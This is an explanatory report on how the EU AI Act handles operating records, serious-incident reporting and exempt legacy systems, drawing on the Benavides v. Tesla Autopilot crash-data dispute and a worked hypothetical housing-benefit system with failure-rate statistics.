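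For tools that give scores, the ratio may not describe the employer's decisions. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio for women is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences across the whole range of scores. They also recommend that employers register an audit with the authority before using a tool, and that the authority publish all audits in one place. The city could then at least identify which registered employers had not renewed their audits.

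## A fatal Tesla crash: data recovered years later

The auditors in New York often lacked data because nobody had collected it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the data existed within minutes of the crash, but the victims' side could not read it for five and a half years.

The AI Act's conformity assessment and its duty to report serious incidents do not cover cars. National authorities approve each type of car under the EU's vehicle rules, mainly Regulation (EU) 2018/858. But many providers of high-risk systems will store operating records as Tesla did, on their own servers and in their own formats, so the same dispute could arise over a system the Act does cover.

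### The crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit rural road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

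The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) separates the agreed facts from the disputed ones. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. About a minute before the crash, the display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake. The car later detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake.

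Tesla also had records of McGee's repeated misuse of Autopilot. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park and then Drive. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Under a monitoring plan like those Article 72 requires, a provider could count how many drivers do the same and treat the result as a warning about the design.

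### What the car sent and what Tesla looked for

After a collision, the car's Autopilot computer packs its video and sensor data into one file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. Electrek (2025), a news site on electric vehicles, reports that the upload took about three minutes in the fatal crash and that Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes testimony that this was standard practice.

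Two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's media unit and Autopilot computer to a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged at a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from the media unit and told the investigator that the data were corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence that contradicted it. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that switching the computer on could start software updates and put the snapshot at risk.

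The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's response. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs. It searched for the snapshot under two identifiers, one for the Autopilot computer and one for the trip, found no match for either, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In May 2024, Tesla told the court it had already handed over all the log data it had.

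### How the plaintiffs recovered the file

The Highway Patrol still had both computers and released them to the plaintiffs in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' technical adviser, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence, and the two sides eventually agreed to let him access the data himself.

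That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents on his laptop. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The confirmation disproved Tesla's explanation that the car had never sent the file.

Tesla then admitted that it had possessed the snapshot since the start of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs accused it of misleading the police, hiding the file and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial. She refused in April 2025. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data, but she found that it had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot. She thought the delay had not damaged their case because they had the data three months before the trial.

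It remains unresolved whether someone at Tesla deliberately deleted the copy in the company's central database. A software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Bloom made no such finding, and her order states that the snapshot was on Tesla's servers all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes to the trial judge a finding of "willful" violations that a state judge made in a different case.

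### What the data showed

The hacker used the snapshot to make a video of what the car's software had detected. In it, the software detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, while planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet per second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact. The plaintiffs claimed that radar data in logs Tesla produced late showed the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have been nearly four seconds before the impact.

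Both sides relied on the video at trial. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that he would have had plenty of time to react if he had been looking. The video doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows what the car detected but not what a reasonably safe car should have done. One of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have engaged. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) cites tests in which none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed.

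### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs' main arguments that Autopilot was defective were that Tesla had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and had not done enough to keep them attentive. The plaintiffs could have made both arguments without the snapshot, though the video probably made the arguments more vivid.

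Tesla's failure to find the file may have hurt it more than the file's contents did. Its own lawyer described the file to the jury as "amazingly helpful" to its defence. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew about the alleged defects. Tesla says this inflamed the jury. It quotes Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, who told the press she thought a "cover up" of data led to the punitive damages. Jurors don't give reasons, so her view is only a guess, but if she is right, failing to find the file cost Tesla heavily.

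Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The states argue that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla also says a pre-trial agreement limits the total to $172 million, which the plaintiffs dispute (Michigan Public, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

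### When a provider must report an incident

Suppose that in 2028 a city uses AI to control its traffic lights, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. Two conflicting directions get a green light at once, and a cyclist dies. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the outcomes in the table. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened.

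| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Death | 10 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a widespread infringement, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. These deadlines are maximums. The provider must normally report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and after a death, as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The city, as deployer, must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. If the city learns of the death on 6 March, the provider should plan to report by 16 March, even if the city informs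 it late. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries. A death involving the sepsis tool would therefore be reported through that system.

The provider must judge whether its own system contributed to the harm, often using data that only it holds. A company that blames the user entirely, as Tesla blamed McGee, may conclude that it has nothing to report. That position is hard to defend when the system also failed to warn the user, because the definition includes the word "indirectly". The Commission published draft guidance on such questions in September 2025 and consulted on it until November. Providers should check whether a final version has replaced the draft before they rely on the draft's examples.

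### Preserving the records and opening them

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and cooperate with the authorities. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Such a rule should cover steps like switching on the Autopilot computer, if that risked overwriting the snapshot.

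However, the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission. The rule also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so it might not stop a routine deletion like the one in McGee's car, which happened before any investigation began.

Article 75a(6), added in 2026, gives the Commission's AI Office the power to order that data be kept. The AI Office supervises only some AI systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. National authorities supervise the rest, so the traffic-light case would normally fall to them. General product law lets them demand documents and data and inspect premises, but it does not give them an equally explicit power to order that data be kept. They would do well to ask for all relevant data to be kept when they first write to the provider and the city. Even a binding order cannot preserve data deleted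 before it arrives.

The authority's rights to documents, logs and data sets under Articles 21 and 74 might not have been enough in Key Largo. The police investigator had the right computer in 2019 but depended on the manufacturer's technician to read it. An authority needs its own specialists or an independent laboratory, and should have them copy the storage before anyone switches the device on.

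The cyclist's family has no right under the AI Act to see the authority's file. But under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the family presents a plausible claim. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The presumption would pressure a company to search properly, whether it was hiding the file or had only looked in the wrong place.

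### Three reasons a record may be missing

When a company reports that it has no data, an outsider can't tell whether nobody made a record, somebody lost it, or the company still has it but can't or won't find it. These failures need different safeguards.

A court order cannot recover data that the system never recorded. The Model S did not report why Autopilot shut itself off, and if the software did not store the reason, it is lost. The logging duty in Article 12 guards against this, together with a test before launch to check that the system records faults as well as normal operation. Similarly, EU vehicle rules have required every new car since July 2024 to have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around the time of a collision.

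Losing an existing record is a failure of preservation. The copy in McGee's car survived because the police kept the computer and nothing had overwritten the file. The Act's six-month minimum retention period for logs would not have been enough on its own, because the estate sued after two years. The traffic-light company should program its system to suspend deletion after any suspected serious incident, and to keep the local copy until someone has opened the server copy and found it complete.

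When only one party can read a record, others need a way to access it without that party's help. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A city that follows these instructions can keep its own readable copy. The system could also send the city a receipt with the name and hash of each incident file, so that if the company can't find a file, no one takes that as proof that it never arrived. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Tighter controls can also protect drivers' data from thieves, so a company need not remove them, but it should be ready to give an independent examiner the keys.

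## A system already in service: what late collection costs

The Tesla crash file still existed when the plaintiffs looked for it, but many AI systems already in use create no comparable records. The AI Act does not yet require their providers to start keeping them.

Suppose that on 1 March 2025 a software company launched a system that helps a city decide on applications for housing benefit. A language model from an outside supplier reads the payslips and bank statements. The company's own program adds up the income and recommends approval or refusal, and a city employee decides. The city receives 100 applications a day through its website, weekends included. The software stores the final decision but not the recommendation or the income figure behind it, and each update overwrites the old settings. Like Amsterdam's model, the system would fall under Annex III.

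### How long the exemption lasts

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties begin, which is 2 December 2027 for this system. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly on or after that date. According to recital 39 of the amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union, the decisive date is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. As long as the design stays the same, the company could sell its 2025 system to ten more cities in 2028 without assessing it.

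This company's exemption is temporary because providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. *Recital 177* in the Act's preamble gives public accountability as the reason. A CV tool that another company launched in 2025 for private employers could stay exempt indefinitely.

In the legal text, the deadline of 2 August 2030 appears only in the rule on older systems, so a benefits system launched in 2028 would have to comply from the start. The law firm Cooley, however, lists that date as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

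Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is hard to apply to an exempt system, because the definition of a substantial modification compares the change with what the provider planned in the first conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's paper on updates to AI systems, notes a similar gap for general-purpose systems, which also lack an assessed starting point. If the benefits company keeps no record of its 2025 design, it may be unable to show an inspector in 2029 how little the system has changed.

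Even with good records, some changes would be hard to classify. CERRE treats retraining on recent data, a different cut-off and a new version of the supplier's model as borderline cases, and the European Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. Recital 128 says a change of operating system may affect compliance, so an overdue technical upgrade could end the exemption. A change of purpose, such as using the system for disability benefits, also counts under Recital 177, but Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design.

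The rule creates some poor incentives. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that only modifications after 2 December 2027 bring an older system under the requirements. A company could therefore rush out a redesign in November 2027, or put off a useful repair in 2028 for fear of losing the exemption.

### How many cases a claim needs

Attaching another person's income to an application is one of the worst errors the benefits system could make. The company suspects that this happens more often to people whose names come from another alphabet, because different offices spell those names differently. This group files 5 of the 100 daily applications. The company wants to show that the error occurs in fewer than 0.1% of the group's cases. The Act sets no such limit and does not require this calculation, so the numbers are only an illustration.

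If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the company needs 3,000 cases without a failure, which take 600 days to arrive at 5 a day. To finish by 2 December 2027, the company had to start recording by about 11 April 2026.

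Across all applicants, 3,000 cases arrive in 30 days, but the overall failure rate could hide the problem. If the system fails for 1% of the group and for nobody else, that rate is 0.05%, well below the limit.

A single failure makes the wait much longer.

| Failures found | Cases needed for a bound of 0.1% | Days | Finished, if recording starts on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 600 | August 2028 |
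| 1 | about 4,750 | 950 | August 2029 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 1,260 | June 2030 |

The company will probably need more than the minimum of 3,000 cases. Even if the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in that many cases is only 22%. A limit of 1% would require only 300 cases, or 60 days, so the company should consider carefully which limit the harm justifies before it plans the recording.

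The formula also assumes independent cases. If every household applies twice and the software repeats any mistake, 3,000 applications count as only 1,500 independent cases, and the bound doubles to 0.2%.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

An application counts towards the 3,000 only once somebody knows whether the system used the right income. Suppose the city checks this a year later by comparing the benefits it paid with tax records. To have 3,000 checked cases by December 2027, the company would have had to start recording around 11 April 2025, six weeks after launch.

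The city makes no such comparison for applicants it has refused, because it paid them nothing. Yet these mistakes will be most common among the refusals, because someone else's income usually makes an applicant look too rich. The city learns of a mistaken refusal only if the applicant objects. If one in five wrongly refused applicants objects, the absence of successful objections in 3,000 cases shows only that the true failure rate is below about 0.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 15,000 cases, or more than eight years. The one-in-five figure would itself be a guess, since the city cannot count people who never object.

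A better method is for staff to read the payslips themselves, without seeing the system's figure, and then compare the two readings. This removes the year's delay and the need to guess about objections. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 750 hours and cost €30,000 at €40 an hour. The company could start with 300 checks for €3,000, which would support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate if staff found no failures. It could not get the group's applications any sooner by spending more.

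Staff could also have checked past cases if the software had stored the income it used for each applicant. The group had filed about 3,200 applications between the launch and early December 2026, enough for the whole calculation. The city still has many of the payslips, so it can work out what those applicants earned, but the software kept only the final decision.

### Starting now or at the redesign

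Suppose the company releases a redesign on 1 March 2029, with a different language model and a new way of matching names. The redesign ends the exemption, so the company has to complete a conformity assessment before the city uses the new version.

If the company started recording on 1 January 2027, it has about 79,000 applications by then, including 3,950 from the group. Where staff have established the correct income, the company can run the new version on the same applications and compare it with the old one case by case. Without that test, the records don't show how well the new version works. The company also knows which mistakes employees corrected and which they let through, so it can start its risk file with actual failures.

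If the company starts recording only at the redesign, it has to test the new version on invented cases or on whatever it can recover from the city's archive. It may still pass the assessment, because a first assessment doesn't depend on operating records. By the 2030 deadline it could have about 2,600 group cases and, with no failures, an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate. Starting two years late makes surprisingly little difference to that bound. It does more harm in March 2029, when the company has to judge whether the new version is better than the old one and has hardly any checked cases on which to compare them.

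Earlier tests might also save work. CERRE cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects a modification doesn't affect. If the redesign doesn't change the rules for adding up income, a company that has dated its tests of those rules could try to reuse them.

### What nobody can rebuild

The company may not be able to choose when it redesigns the system, because its supplier can withdraw the language model. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) uses a list of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, and 17 of the models lasted less than two years. The list includes only models with a retirement date, so it may understate typical lifetimes. Still, at 5 group cases a day, the company would collect only about 2,500 cases in 16.4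 months, so the supplier might withdraw the model before the count reaches 3,000.

A replacement model can behave quite differently from the original. Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, the replacement recommended by the hosting company Groq, using results from an experiment in which models approved or declined 50 cases. The two models disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of them Llama approved and GPT-OSS declined. The comparison is rough because Ku and Siddiqui paired the results after the experiment and the models had run with different settings. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for the share of changed decisions is 26% to 52%. Random variation explains little of the difference, since repeating a case with the same model rarely changed the decision.

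An applicant who asks in 2029 why the system recommended refusing her in 2026 therefore can't get a reliable answer from the new model. Even the original model might not repeat its explanation. In the experiment, each model received each case three times, and the wording of its stated reasons varied in 40 of 100 combinations of model and case in one model family and 24 of 100 in the other.

Good records could still show the applicant which documents the model received, which instructions it followed and what it recommended, but not whether it would have recommended approval if her name had been spelled differently. Somebody has to test that while the model is available, for example by submitting the same application with two spellings and saving both answers.

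A model is sometimes still available after it is retired. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the company can store a copy. Some models also remain available on another service. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own service in February 2026, while Google Cloud set a later retirement date. The company should therefore record which service it used as well as the model's name.

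Logs can disappear even sooner. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it does not require the company to keep any while the exemption lasts. The company may also have overwritten earlier versions of its own program, including the thresholds and name-matching rules that applied on a given day.

The reasons for design choices are harder to preserve because people often don't record them. A code archive may show that a developer changed the treatment of holiday pay in June 2025. It probably won't show that the city asked for the change, or that the company rejected a safer alternative because it was slow. By 2029 the developer may have left, or may, without meaning to mislead, remember a better reason than the real one.

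The company also has no baseline from before the launch, because nobody recorded how often employees used the wrong income when they read every payslip themselves. A test in 2029 would not recover that figure, because by then the employees will have worked with the software for four years. The company can still measure how the current version and staff perform before the redesign changes both.

### A risk file written afterwards

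Suppose the company writes its first risk file in 2029 and lists confusion between people with similar names as a known hazard. An inspector can't tell whether the company foresaw this in 2025 or learned of it from a complaint in 2028. If the company learned of it late, the hazard can't have influenced the original design, and what the file calls a safety measure may have been done for another reason.

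Thresholds are a more serious problem, because Article 9 requires the provider to set them before testing. A provider that chooses them after seeing four years of results can make a poor system look acceptable without changing any of those results. Suppose a flawed system has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the provider can choose among ten independent tests, the chance that the system passes at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

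One advantage of a late file is that it can include harm that nobody predicted. Amsterdam's bias analysis, for example, had not covered parents, and a file written after the city's pilot would have included them. The company should use such knowledge, but mark which information comes from its 2025 documents and which it learned later. If it backdates the file, it could be fined for giving the authorities misleading information.

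Much of the earlier history may survive in places that nobody thinks of as a compliance archive:

- Supplier invoices and emails can show when the language model changed.
- The code archive and release notes can date changes to the company's own program.
- Support requests can reveal recurring faults and how long the company took to fix them.
- The city's tender documents can show what accuracy the company promised.
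- Objection files can contain the correct income and the reason for a reversal.

The company can also ask former developers about their choices, provided it records their answers as recollections. If an old copy of the whole system survives, the company can run it on stored payslips. It should first check that the copy reproduces known recommendations from the time, such as those in screenshots in objection files.

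Surviving files are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. The city probably keeps disputed cases longer than others, so a sample from its archive would contain a disproportionate share of mistakes. The disputed cases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong.

### The case for waiting

The standards that should explain what to record are unfinished, so a company that designs its logs now may have to redesign them in 2028. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to postpone the duties, cites a public consultation in which 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timetable for the high-risk rules as their main difficulty, because the standards and authorities were late. Commission staff expected the new timetable to spare companies costly retroactive changes. The document also reports that consumer groups and some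 standards bodies feared a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

Cost is another reason to wait. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification another 2–5%. It put total compliance costs at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. For a system that cost €500,000 to develop, compliance and verification together would cost up to €50,000.

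The estimates for a single system were lower. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gave a one-off cost of €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave one version of the assessment a negative opinion.

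Critics thought these figures far too low. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that needed a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) explains much of the gap. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, included the cost of the quality system itself, which he put at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff had left it out because most companies making AI already had one, and they thought including it would be "misleading". CEPS (2021), another think tank, also considered Mueller's estimate for small firms too high and objected that his study had treated whole sectors as high-risk.

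Each side may have been right about different companies. A medical device maker already has a quality system, but a small software firm that sells to cities may not. Both estimates predate the final Act and the 2026 simplifications, so the benefits company can't rely on either for its budget. Neither estimate gives the cost of starting to record early.

The exempt company can also argue that it may never need a conformity assessment if the city plans to abandon the system in 2029, and that most of the money it spent preparing for one would then be wasted.

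Under data protection law, the city also can't keep everything in the applications for years merely because someone might want to study it. The applications reveal people's income, rent and family circumstances, and names can suggest ethnic origin, which EU law specially protects. A leak would hurt people who had no choice but to hand over the documents.

### The reply

These are good reasons to postpone a full quality system or an expensive outside review, but weaker reasons not to record which model the city used today. The company can convert a log to a new format when the standard appears, but only if it has kept one. If each application produces a 20-kilobyte record, excluding the documents, a year's records take up about 730 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

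Checking the records is much more expensive, at an estimated €30,000 for 3,000 payslips. The company could postpone the checks until it knows it will redesign the system, but then the city would have to keep the payslips longer. Checking a small random sample each month would cost more at the start but let the city delete the documents sooner. This seems the better choice for benefits data, because a record of a mistake needs only the correct income and the system's figure, not a copy of the payslip.

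The company can start looking for bias before 2027. According to Recital 9 of the amending law, the legislator made Article 4a, on the use of specially protected data, available before the high-risk duties begin so that providers could prepare. The article now also covers deployers, so the city could do the analysis itself. The same strict limits apply as for the CV tool, so the city may not store applicants' ethnic origin just in case someone needs it in 2029, but it can keep totals that identify nobody.

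A company with a bad system has a reason to delay recording, because records of the system's mistakes could help applicants sue. The city need not agree to this, since its decisions can determine whether people can pay their rent and it also has to comply by August 2030. It can make recording a condition of the next contract.

### Records worth starting now

The benefits company and the city could begin with a small set of records and add others when the standards are ready:

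- **A dated copy of the present system.** It should include the program, the thresholds, the instructions to the language model, and the name, version and hosting service of that model. The company should also note the supplier's planned retirement date and store the model itself if the licence allows.
- **One entry per application.** The entry needs the time, the software version, the income that the system used, its recommendation, the employee's decision and the reason for any override. A case number can link the entry to the city's file without repeating the applicant's name.
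- **Outcomes, including those of refused applicants.** The city should record objections and later corrections, and have someone check a random sample of refusals each month without seeing the recommendation.
- **Totals for groups at risk.** For each group, the company needs the number of applications, checks and mistakes. Without the number of checks, it can't calculate a failure rate.
- **A short note for every change.** The note should say what changed, who decided, why, and which alternative they rejected.
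- **A set of test cases with known answers.** The company should run the old and new versions on these cases before each change, with some applications in two spellings, and save the complete answers. It can use invented names where real ones are unnecessary.
- **A risk list with dates.** The company should write down each risk when it first notices it, and set the limit for an acceptable result before it looks at the data.
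- **A deletion date for each kind of record.** The city could delete payslips soon after checking them and keep software versions and group totals for as long as the system is in use. It should suspend deletion for any case in dispute.
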